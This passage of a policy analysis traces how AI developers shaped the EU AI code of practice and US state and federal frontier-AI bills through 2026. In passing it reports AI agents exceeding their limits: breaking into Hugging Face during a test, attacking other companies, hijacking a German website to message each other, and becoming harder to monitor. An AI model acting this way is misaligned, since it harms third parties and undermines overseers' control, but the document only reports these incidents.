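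The risk of copyright claims only partly explains why some companies signed the code and others refused. Meta had used a large library of pirated books to train its models, and stricter copyright rules could have been expensive for it. But Anthropic, which agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books, signed the copyright chapter. Nemitz and Oueslati suggest that the American companies that refused did so to show support for a US government hostile to European digital rules. This explanation fits Meta better than it fits Google or Microsoft, which had similar reasons to please Washington but signed.

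Meta was on the list for the developers' workshops and called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper. In February 2025 its chief lobbyist said that the company would not sign without significant changes. The third draft, a month later, was softer in several places. Meta's threat may therefore have helped the companies that eventually signed, by making it believable that no one would sign the code.

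Meta can also benefit from the softer code. If a company that refuses to sign has to show that its methods are as effective as the code's, every concession to the signatories lowers the standard it has to match. But such a company has to make that case by itself, and UGGC Avocats reports that the Commission announced stricter checks for companies that did not sign.

The Commission could also make refusing to sign less valuable by formally approving the code for use throughout the EU. Nemitz and Oueslati say this would make the code the official way of judging compliance, even for companies that had not signed. They thought the Commission was using less leverage than it had by treating signatures from large companies as the measure of success.

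### What developers have faced since

For the first year, the Commission could not formally investigate or fine developers. Instead, it held what it calls technical compliance dialogues, which it planned to continue after its new powers began on 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes these talks as the Commission's first choice, with formal powers in reserve. Those powers include testing a model, ordering a developer to reduce risks, taking a model off the market and fining a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover.

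The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It asked each company whether it had signed the code or was complying with the code's three chapters in some other way. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, describes the supervision before the requests as very cooperative.

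Virkkunen said that some developers did not get the questions on safety because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them, as Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported. The Commission sent questions on copyright to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal enquiries. It did not name any of the companies, so we cannot compare signatories with the rest. Staying in touch with officials spared some developers a formal request, but a company can do that without signing the code.

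OpenAI and Anthropic, the two developers known to have faced the most questions about safety, both signed the code in full. In July 2026 an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Anthropic admitted that its software had attacked other companies during tests. In October the Commission asked both companies for information, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. By late November it had asked for more, including how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

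In July, OpenAI had publicly explained how its practices matched the code, according to *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026). Neither this explanation nor its signing of the code protected OpenAI from questions after the incident, and they probably shouldn't have.

The Commission's inquiry into the incidents raised doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). CCIA had objected in 2025 to duties on models still in development, arguing that many would never reach the market. If the Act does not cover such incidents, developers may benefit more from that limit than from most of the wording they obtained in the code.

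xAI ran into trouble mainly under a different law, the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms. In late 2025 and early 2026, people used its chatbot Grok on the social network X to undress real people, including children, in photographs. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites an estimate of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The Commission opened an investigation of X under the act in January 2026, and it was still open in December. Signing the other two chapters of the code would not have prevented that case.

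Meta has faced no publicly known action under the AI Act. In October 2026 it released Muse Wonder, which it presents as a match for ChatGPT and Claude. A model that capable would very probably count as one with systemic risk, and Meta would then owe the full set of duties under the Act whether or not it published the model's weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* (Constantin, 2026) argues that Meta's European duties depend on whether it publishes the weights, because the Act exempts open models from some documentation, but that exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

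Meta's refusal to sign therefore seems to have done it little harm so far, but by early December 2026 formal enforcement had been under way for only four months. Meta also had another eight months to bring its older models into compliance. A serious incident at Meta would better test whether the Commission treats it more harshly than signatories such as OpenAI or Anthropic.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

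Companies kept lobbying after the code was finished. In July 2025 CCIA asked for a delay to the duties on models, which the Commission refused. In November the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that included changes to the AI Act. The package took effect in July 2026.

The largest change concerned "high-risk" systems, which companies use for purposes such as hiring, education and health care. The Omnibus delayed most of the rules for these systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for systems built into regulated products until August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The duties on general-purpose models and the AI Office's powers over them began on schedule. The Commission's summary mentions no relaxation of the duties, and Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the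 EU AI Office Actually Have?*, written while lawmakers were still negotiating, found that the delay would not directly affect the powers.

The Omnibus tightened the law in one area. After the Grok scandal, lawmakers used it to ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, from 2 December 2026. Civil-society groups had earlier objected that the third draft of the code made measures against child sexual abuse material optional, but concessions in a voluntary code did not protect developers from the ban.

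Developers' visible gains on the rules for their models therefore came from the drafting, and later lobbying added little or nothing. For companies that sell high-risk systems, the delay of at least a year was probably worth more than any change to the code, but lobbying was not the only reason for it. The technical standards that would have helped those companies comply were not ready, and the Commission's original proposal tied the delay to the completion of those standards.

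That difference may have worked against the model developers. Sellers of high-risk systems had a respectable argument for more time because the standards were unfinished. OpenAI, Google and the others helped finish the code and then signed it, which made it harder for them to argue the same for their models. If they had all refused, they might still not have won a delay, because the Commission could have written its own rules in place of the code.

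## AI developers and the state laws of California, New York and Illinois

In the EU, developers bargained over the details of duties that were already law. No American state had imposed such duties by early 2024, so a developer that fought a state bill could hope for no rule at all. That February Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a California bill meant to stop the most powerful AI models from causing catastrophes. It never became law, but California, New York and Illinois have since adopted laws that reuse parts of it.

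### Anthropic bargains over SB 1047

The first version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and models of similar ability. Before training one, a developer had to decide whether it could reasonably rule out hazardous capabilities, such as helping someone cause mass casualties with a biological weapon or $500 million of damage with cyberattacks. If it could, it had to certify this under penalty of perjury to a new state office called the Frontier Model Division. If not, it had to write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down, and it could not start training while an unreasonable risk remained.

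Anthropic (2024) wrote to the chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee in July 2024, by which time the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Anthropic objected mainly that the state could sue a company over its safety plan before anything had gone wrong, when nobody yet knew which precautions worked. It proposed that companies publish plans and decide for themselves what to put in them. The state would punish a company only for having no plan, ignoring its plan or lying about it, or for creating an imminent risk of catastrophe. If a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe, the company would share the liability. Anthropic promised to support the bill if legislators made all of its changes.

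Wiener amended the bill about three weeks later. The table draws on Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, which lists the amendments, and on the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the text that both chambers passed at the end of August. Calvin is a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which backed the bill.

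| Anthropic's request | The amended bill |
|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Abolished it, but gave its main tasks to an existing agency |
| Almost no enforcement before harm occurs | Limited penalties to cases of harm or imminent risk, but let the attorney general seek court orders earlier |
| Make the quality of a company's safety plan count in judging whether it took reasonable care | Added |
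| Remove references to perjury | Removed |
| Drop a rule on uniform prices for computing power and models | Dropped |
| Drop the duty on cloud companies to check their customers | Kept |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident, instead of 72 hours | Kept 72 hours |
| Protect fewer whistleblowers, and exclude contractors | Kept most of the protection, but simplified contractors' duties |

Wiener was trying to satisfy other critics besides Anthropic. Calvin attributes the amendments to conversations with industry, academics and open-source developers, and the removal of the Frontier Model Division to a general worry about bureaucracy. The clause on the quality of safety plans is better evidence of Anthropic's own influence, because Anthropic asked for it specifically, as part of a theory of liability set out in its letter. According to the Los Angeles Times (2024), Wiener said the amendments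 took account of Anthropic's concerns.

The sponsors' own judgement best explains what they refused to change. Legislators had widened the whistleblower protections only that June, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024). The change came shortly after workers at Google and OpenAI published a letter and after reports about how OpenAI treated departing employees. On this point, the developers' staff had more influence than Anthropic.

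On August 21 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the sponsors' new text was "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill" (Anthropic, 2024). He said its benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that Anthropic was not certain.

That support was probably sincere in the sense used earlier, since Anthropic already had a safety policy much like the plans the bill required. The bill would have forced competitors without such a policy to write one, but it largely spared small companies, and the rivals it would have bound could handle the paperwork at least as easily as Anthropic could. This weakens the criticism, which someone could still make, that Anthropic was raising rivals' costs.

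### The other developers help to stop it

OpenAI wrote to Wiener on the same day that Amodei wrote to Newsom. OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill, mainly because it thought that the federal government should regulate risks to national security. It also warned that companies and engineers might leave California. According to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024), Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision. This is slightly unfair, since OpenAI did object to giving state agencies power over chemical, biological and nuclear risks, but it did not ask for any changes to the wording in its letter. It had had the chance to ask, since it thanked Wiener's staff in the letter for months of discussions.

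Google sent a letter in June arguing that the bill would hurt innovation and do little about known risks, according to *Big Tech and the little guy* (2024). Meta wrote that the bill would endanger the open-source models start-ups depend on and would "rely on standards that do not exist", as quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory (2024). After the bill passed, the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) and allied trade groups asked Newsom to veto it, telling him that "there was no fixing this bill". Members of Congress from California, including Nancy Pelosi, had also opposed it.

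Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he rejected OpenAI's main argument and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. Smaller, specialised models might turn out to be as dangerous, he argued, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". Trade groups had made the same argument.

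A year later, however, Newsom signed a law whose main duties apply only to developers that have trained the largest models and earn more than $500 million a year, so the focus on size cannot have been a decisive objection. Newsom also wrote that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and he probably did not want to impose strict duties that most of them opposed. No public document shows how much the developers' letters mattered to him compared with the objections from Congress, but he probably would not have vetoed a bill that OpenAI, Google and Meta had all supported.

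Anthropic had therefore improved a bill that never took effect, and the companies that opposed it got the outcome they wanted for at least a year.

### From safety mandates to disclosure

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, to recommend how the state should regulate AI. The group published its final report in June 2025, and Wiener used it as the basis for SB 53. The Senate had already passed an earlier version of the bill by 37 votes to none. In endorsing SB 53, Anthropic summed up the group's approach as "trust but verify", meaning that companies should disclose how they handle risks and others should be able to check.

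The table shows how much the text had changed by September 2025. Its last column is based on an official analysis by the California Legislature (2025) and on the law itself, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (California Legislature, 2025).

| | SB 1047 as introduced, February 2024 | SB 1047 as amended and passed, August 2024 | SB 53 as passed, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
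| Covered | Models above 10²⁶ operations, or of similar ability | Models above 10²⁶ operations that cost over $100 million | Full duties for developers above 10²⁶ operations with over $500 million in yearly revenue, lighter ones for the rest |
| Limits on training and release | No training while an unreasonable risk remains | No release if the risk is unreasonable | None |
| Safety plan | Must give "reasonable assurance" and meet the state's criteria | Must reflect "reasonable care"; published with redactions | Published and followed; the company decides the standards |
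| Ability to shut a model down | Required unless the developer has ruled out hazardous capabilities | Required | Not required |
| Outside audits | "As appropriate" | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | On terms set by the new division | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent |
| Checks on cloud customers | Required | Required | None |
| Harm in question | Mass casualties from weapons, $500 million of damage, or comparable threats | Mass casualties, $500 million of damage, or comparable harms | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of damage |

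Penalties also fell. Under the amended SB 1047, a first violation that caused harm could have cost a developer 10% of what it had spent on computing power for the model, or more than $10 million for any newly trained model the bill covered. The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million.

SB 53 looks much like the bill that Anthropic asked for in July 2024. Companies write their own plans, no new regulator judges the contents, and the state punishes companies mainly for failing to publish, follow or honestly describe them. The law also includes the 15-day reporting period that Wiener had refused a year before, and it requires no checks on cloud customers. But it leaves out what Anthropic had called the core of its proposal, shared liability for a developer whose poor plan contributed to a catastrophe. In the August 2024 letter, Amodei had warned that with transparency alone, companies could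 declare very weak practices and face little more than public disapproval.

In 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53 anyway and praised it for relying on disclosure rather than the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. Under SB 53, companies that break their own commitments face fines as well as public disapproval, and injured people can still sue under ordinary law. Even so, the companies that stopped SB 1047 had made California's eventual law milder than the one Anthropic had said it wanted.

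The resemblance doesn't prove that Senator Scott Wiener took the new design from Anthropic. His office presents SB 53 as writing into law the voluntary commitments that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made, so that all of them compete on equal terms. Those commitments were about as safe a starting point as Wiener could have found after losing a bill with stricter duties. The veto of that bill probably best explains the overall move to disclosure, and the expert report gave both Wiener and Newsom a respectable reason for it. The 15-day period is the detail most likely to have come from Anthropic's letter, though other companies may have asked for it too.

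Anthropic told legislators that SB 53 would formalise what it and many competitors already did, and that without a law they might cut back on safety and disclosure in order to compete. Under the law, its rivals could no longer save money by dropping practices that Anthropic wanted to keep. But the law holds each company to the framework it writes for itself, so a competitor can promise less from the start. A developer can also keep influencing its duties after the law has passed by rewriting its framework, as banks could with their own risk models under Basel II.

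### Who softened SB 53

Legislators weakened SB 53 further in September 2025. The bill's three sponsors included Encode Justice and the Secure AI Project, which campaign for AI safety rules. In July, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) had added yearly outside audits from 2030, following the experts' recommendation to use third-party assessments. On September 5, Wiener accepted 13 amendments that removed the audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and excluded contractors from the whistleblower protections. Developers also no longer had to publish their assessments of risks from models they used only internally, and would instead send the state confidential summaries.

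The companies lobbied partly through their trade associations. CalChamber, TechNet and CCIA, which had also lobbied on the EU code, opposed the bill unless Wiener amended it further, but thanked him for recent improvements. Anthropic was the only major developer to support the bill publicly, according to the San Francisco Public Press (2026). Anthropic had also spent $200,000 lobbying on the bill, and its letter of support describes the softened text, including the confidential summaries. The company may have asked for some of the changes or settled for what others had obtained.

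People who wanted an early warning system particularly criticized one amendment. The July text required a developer to report any theft of a model's weights, but the final text requires a report only if the theft leads to death or injury. A safety expert told the San Francisco Public Press that such a theft should be reported immediately, because a thief could remove the safeguards that stop a model from explaining how to build a bioweapon.

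The newspaper attributes these changes to industry lobbying, which probably explains most of them, but its evidence is mainly the timing and the lobbyists' known complaints. Wiener did not respond to its request for his correspondence with companies, and legislative officials refused to release it, citing an exemption in California's open-records law. Wiener's desire to avoid a second veto would explain the amendments equally well. The two explanations are hard to separate because a company's complaint is more persuasive when the governor has already vetoed one bill.

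Lobbying by the trade groups does not explain all of the amendments. The bill's revenue threshold rose from $100 million to $500 million, which spared smaller developers. The trade groups wanted the bill to cover dangerous models regardless of who made them, and they quoted the expert report's warning against thresholds based on company size. The committee had introduced the threshold to protect start-ups, so the sponsors' own judgement, or pressure from start-ups and their investors, is a better explanation for the increase. Both sides used the experts selectively. The sponsors cited them in favour of audits and the trade groups cited them against the revenue threshold, but the final law did not follow the experts on either point.

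The definition of a catastrophe changed too, and other states have since copied the new one. SB 1047 had required either "mass casualties", with no number given, or $500 million of damage. In July 2025 SB 53 set the threshold at more than 100 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage. By September the number of people had fallen to 50, and the official analysis of the amendments gives no reason. A lower number makes developers plan for more kinds of accident, so they are unlikely to have asked for it. The sponsors may have wanted something in return for their concessions, but that is a guess.

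Newsom signed SB 53 in late September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

### New York adopts most of California's text

New York's legislature had passed a stricter bill that June, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. It prohibited developers from releasing models that posed too great a risk and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It also required developers to report safety incidents, including theft of a model's weights, within 72 hours. Legislators received 79 letters about the bill, and 73 supported it.

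Instead of vetoing a bill, a New York governor can offer to sign it if legislative leaders promise to pass a second bill that amends it, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. In December, Governor Kathy Hochul sent back the RAISE Act with its whole text crossed out and replaced by almost the exact words of SB 53, Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reports. She reportedly threatened to veto the bill if the sponsors refused the changes.

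Accounts differ on how much of the rewrite was the developers' doing. City & State New York (2025) described it as made at the behest of wealthy AI developers. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reported that lobbyists had argued that companies needed the same rules in every state. But Transformer's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat* cited sources who said Hochul's proposal went further than the state's technology lobby, Tech:NYC, had asked. Tech:NYC had told legislators that it preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to California's.

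Andrew Gounardes, the bill's sponsor in the state senate, told the San Francisco Public Press that he had felt heavy pressure from venture capitalists. He also said that Hochul's office had insisted on following California and that the sponsors could not persuade it otherwise. In her signing memo, Hochul called the changes "certain clarifications". Both supporters of the bill and investors who opposed it had helped raise money for her re-election, so donations alone do not explain her choice.

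The threat of a veto best explains why the sponsors gave way. Lobbying probably helps explain why Hochul wanted a milder law, and SB 53 gave her a finished text that another Democratic governor had already signed. If California had kept its July version, she could have asked for uniform rules and still ended up with a law requiring developers to report every theft of weights. So whoever obtained the September amendments in Sacramento also benefited from them in New York.

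The sponsors won back a little before Hochul signed the bill on December 19, keeping the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and obtaining a new state office to receive the reports. Alex Bores, the sponsor in the Assembly, said they had "defeated last-ditch attempts from AI oligarchs to wipe out this bill". But the deadline became much less useful because the agreed text also adopted California's narrower definition of an incident.

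The deal also partly met a request that the trade groups had failed to win in California. They had wanted SB 53 to make clear that a developer is not responsible for models that unaffiliated parties have substantially modified. Under Hochul's memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), a developer reporting an incident may explain the limits of what it knows if an unaffiliated company has modified the model.

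Hochul signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amendments removed the ban on releasing unsafe models, cut the penalties by 90% and delayed the start to January 2027. The San Francisco Public Press calculated that the borrowed provisions are about a 95% match for California's. Gounardes said he was happy with the result but would come back to try to improve it.

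### OpenAI and Anthropic back rival bills in Illinois

In Illinois, the developers split more directly, with the two best-known ones backing different bills. Bill Cunningham, a Democratic state senator, introduced SB 3444 in February 2026. It covered disasters that killed or seriously injured 100 or more people or caused at least $1 billion of property damage, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026). A developer would not be liable for such a disaster if it had not caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly and had published safety, security and transparency reports on its website.

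OpenAI came out in support of SB 3444 that April. Until then it had mostly opposed bills that might make developers liable, according to a WIRED report quoted in Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026), and several policy experts thought SB 3444 more extreme than anything it had backed before. Anthropic had proposed in 2024 that a poor safety plan should make a developer more likely to be liable for a catastrophe, whereas under the bill OpenAI supported, publishing similar reports would have helped to protect the developer from liability.

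Unlike the workers' compensation laws of the 1910s, SB 3444 offered victims no payment in place of a lawsuit. It offered them only access to the developer's reports before the harm occurred.

Anthropic opposed SB 3444 and supported SB 3261. According to Fortune (2026), SB 3261 would have required developers to publish plans for public safety and child protection and to report incidents that could kill or seriously injure 50 or more people. It would also have made them liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. Experts told Fortune that SB 3444 set a very low bar and was unlikely to pass in a state that had led on AI regulation. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored SB 53, also thought it had a slim chance of passing.

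Illinois instead enacted a third bill, SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. It builds on the laws of California and New York (Dougherty, 2026) and adds the yearly independent audits that California's legislators had removed. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls these audits a significant step beyond the other two states' laws. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) lists the law's main new features as the audits, stronger internal procedures for whistleblowers and a ban on local AI rules. The list does not include protection from liability, which was OpenAI's main aim in SB 3444.

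The sponsors' own judgement probably best explains the audits. They had a Californian draft to work from, and Governor Pritzker did not use the threat of a veto to remove the audits. He said he would sign the bill as soon as it had passed, according to WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*. Audits were also easier for developers to accept than limits on release would have been. In his letter of August 2024, Amodei had named outside auditors as one way to keep regulation adaptable, although he worried about how California would supervise them.

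Developers that had avoided audits in California kept that advantage for less than a year. Because they generally offer the same models across the country, one strict state can undo much of what they have gained in the others. Illinois lawmakers estimated that the three states together make up about 40% of the American AI market, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine considers their laws a national standard in practice.

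Illinois's audits will be narrower than those in SB 1047, which would have required auditors to check whether a developer had taken reasonable care to prevent a catastrophe. Auditors in Illinois will check whether each company follows its own framework, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains. A company with modest commitments could therefore pass more easily than one with ambitious ones. The audit requirement starts in January 2028, two years earlier than California's audits would have, unless a federal law overrides it first.

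## AI developers and federal rules in the United States in 2026

California's law took effect in January 2026, and developers that disliked the spread of such laws wanted a single national rule to replace them. Congress had not passed any law on frontier AI by early December, so nobody can yet compare a finished federal rule with what Congress would have passed without lobbying. But legislators and one developer wrote a series of draft bills during the year, and the drafts changed substantially in six months.

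### A federal override of state laws

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. It created a Justice Department task force to sue states over those laws, and it put some federal broadband money at risk for states that kept them. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, and the office of Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, said the next day that only Congress could preempt state laws. Congress was far from doing so. Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* describes a partisan split over preemption even in bills to protect children online.

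The administration also pressured state legislators. Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's House, had proposed a bill much like California's law. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the majority leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). A House committee had approved the bill without dissent, but it died in the Senate. Developers that wanted to stop such a bill could rely largely on the White House to oppose it.

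Jay Obernolte, a California Republican in the US House, spent months looking for a Democrat who would back a bill to override state AI laws. The Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, reports that he persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, who wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had moved her to support a bill. On June 4 they released a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which would have required developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish safety frameworks. In return, it would have overridden, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

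That week Trump signed an order inviting developers to submit frontier models for a voluntary 30-day review, the two sponsors wrote in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). His administration was sceptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

Industry, civil-society groups and unions opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser, head of the Alliance for Secure AI, praised its attention to catastrophic risk but objected, in a story reposted on ArcaMax, that a national standard should protect people at least as much as it preempts state law. On June 16, a group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing the three-year freeze. They expected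 the technology industry to use it in court to strike down state measures.

### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill on July 23 with two more members from each party (Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The bill puts developers into three tiers (US House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

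| Who | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Those with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Also publish and follow a safety framework; pay for a yearly outside audit of whether they follow it |
| Those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Also hire a licensed verifier to assess whether the framework is good enough |

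The top tier's duty goes further than the Illinois law, under which auditors check only whether a company keeps its own promises. But the verifiers would pass a developer if its model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a very useful model could pass even if it was quite dangerous.

Much of the bill comes from California's SB 53. The bill uses that law's definition of a catastrophic risk almost word for word, including the thresholds for casualties and damage. It also takes from SB 53 the duty to send officials, normally every three months, a summary of risks from models used only inside the company. The 72-hour deadline matches New York's.

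FRONTIER would also reverse some of what developers had gained in California. It would require them to report any theft of a model's weights, whereas California requires a report only if someone dies or is injured. The maximum fine would be $1 million per violation, as in California, but each day would count as a new violation, so breaking the law for a month could cost $30 million.

In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes independent verifiers, praised the bill for creating a market of verifiers accountable for real-world outcomes. They would be only partly accountable. A verifier could lose its licence, but the bill would protect it from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless it had committed wilful misconduct.

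The clause on state laws had narrowed since June. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in the areas of risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. Those areas cover most of what SB 53 does. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, ARI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, objected to the clause and to the lack of any channel for whistleblowers.

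### The summer's incidents and the White House Accord

On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face during an internal test. Two days later Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful systems. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. It might not have covered the Hugging Face breach, which began during a test of an unreleased model.

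More incidents came to light in early September, when Reuters revealed that OpenAI agents had hijacked a German website in May and turned it into a message board for each other, and that OpenAI officials had known for weeks. Irwin (2026) pointed out in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* that the Senate was then still on its summer recess. House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached a full House vote by mid-September, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

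*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would give AI companies a legal duty of care, would let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that John Thune, the Senate Republican leader, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were working on a bill but seemed a long way from agreement.

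That month Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on the industry to slow down, warning that AI agents working together might seize the whole internet in as little as six months. Trump dismissed such calls as coming from "negative forces". On September 29, however, he signed the White House Accord with Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and relies largely on measures such as internal and external safety auditors, but leaves room for later regulation.

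In Washington, the companies promised to accept the kind of outside audit that California's legislators had removed from SB 53 a year before. A promise is easier to drop than a legal duty, but the White House followed up by creating a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under the Director of National Intelligence. In December, the task force gave developers until the end of the month to hire outside auditors.

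Developers also had reason to doubt that the government would leave them alone under voluntary rules. In June the government had made Anthropic suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, although no statute on frontier AI set out when it could do so.

### Anthropic's draft bill

On October 16 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to a few congressional offices. The table compares the draft with FRONTIER as introduced in July. Details of the draft come from *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026), CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* and Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*.

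| | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm that justifies stopping a model | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage | The same |
| Causes that count | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, a model evading its developer's control | These, plus chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons and serious crimes committed without human oversight |
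| Who can stop a model | A federal judge in Washington, if the Commerce Department asks | The Secretary of Commerce, by an order that takes effect at once |
| Outside evaluators | Register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves | Need a licence, which the department can revoke |
| Pay | Developers may pay them, but not according to the result | Developers hire them, under conflict-of-interest rules that the department would write |
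| Warning of imminent danger | To the department within 72 hours | The same |
| Federal safety standards | The department could not set any | The department writes minimum requirements for safety frameworks and reviews them every year |
| State laws | Overrides rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports; states could not suspend a model over catastrophic risk | Overrides new duties in the same three areas |
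| Whistleblowers | Protected | No channel for reports |

Both federal texts take their threshold from California's SB 53, which uses it to determine which dangers a company has to plan for. The federal texts also use it to determine when the government may intervene. A company can plan for a disaster that might kill 50 people without knowing whether one will ever happen, but officials who want to stop a model would have to show that a disaster of that size was imminent.

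The draft would also have barred every other federal agency and officer from suspending a model. A judge would have decided each question "without deference" to the Commerce Department or the evaluators, and would have had to consider the harm an order might do to the developer, its users and the public.

### The critics and the company's reply

Nathan Calvin, who had worked for a backer of SB 1047 and was now at Encode, a sponsor of SB 53, thought the draft would protect people less than existing law. State courts can already order a company to stop doing something dangerous, and the draft would have taken that power away in the cases that matter most. It would also have given federal judges a list of reasons not to act, without mentioning the harm a model might do if it kept running.

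Other critics cited Anthropic's own framework for federal law, published in June, which advised Congress not to override state laws without a federal regime at least as strong as the framework's best measures. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, argued that the draft was weaker than the framework and in places weaker than state law. Zvi Mowshowitz, whose newsletter thezvi collected many of these reactions, accused Anthropic of trying to get state laws overridden while Republicans still controlled Congress. Philip Morris reasoned in much the same way in 2001, when it wanted a Republican Congress to write a tobacco law before a Democratic one could.

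Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI had a more mixed view. He called the draft "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other leading developers had offered. He preferred its rules on evaluators' access to information and its requirement for ongoing evaluation to those in FRONTIER, although FRONTIER also provides for continuing assessment and a report at least every six months. He thought the draft was much weaker than FRONTIER on federal rulemaking and emergency shutdowns. He also thought a new bill should go further than FRONTIER because opinion had moved towards safety since July. He was surprised that the evaluators would not need a licence, because unlicensed evaluators would compete to offer developers the cheapest and least troublesome audit.

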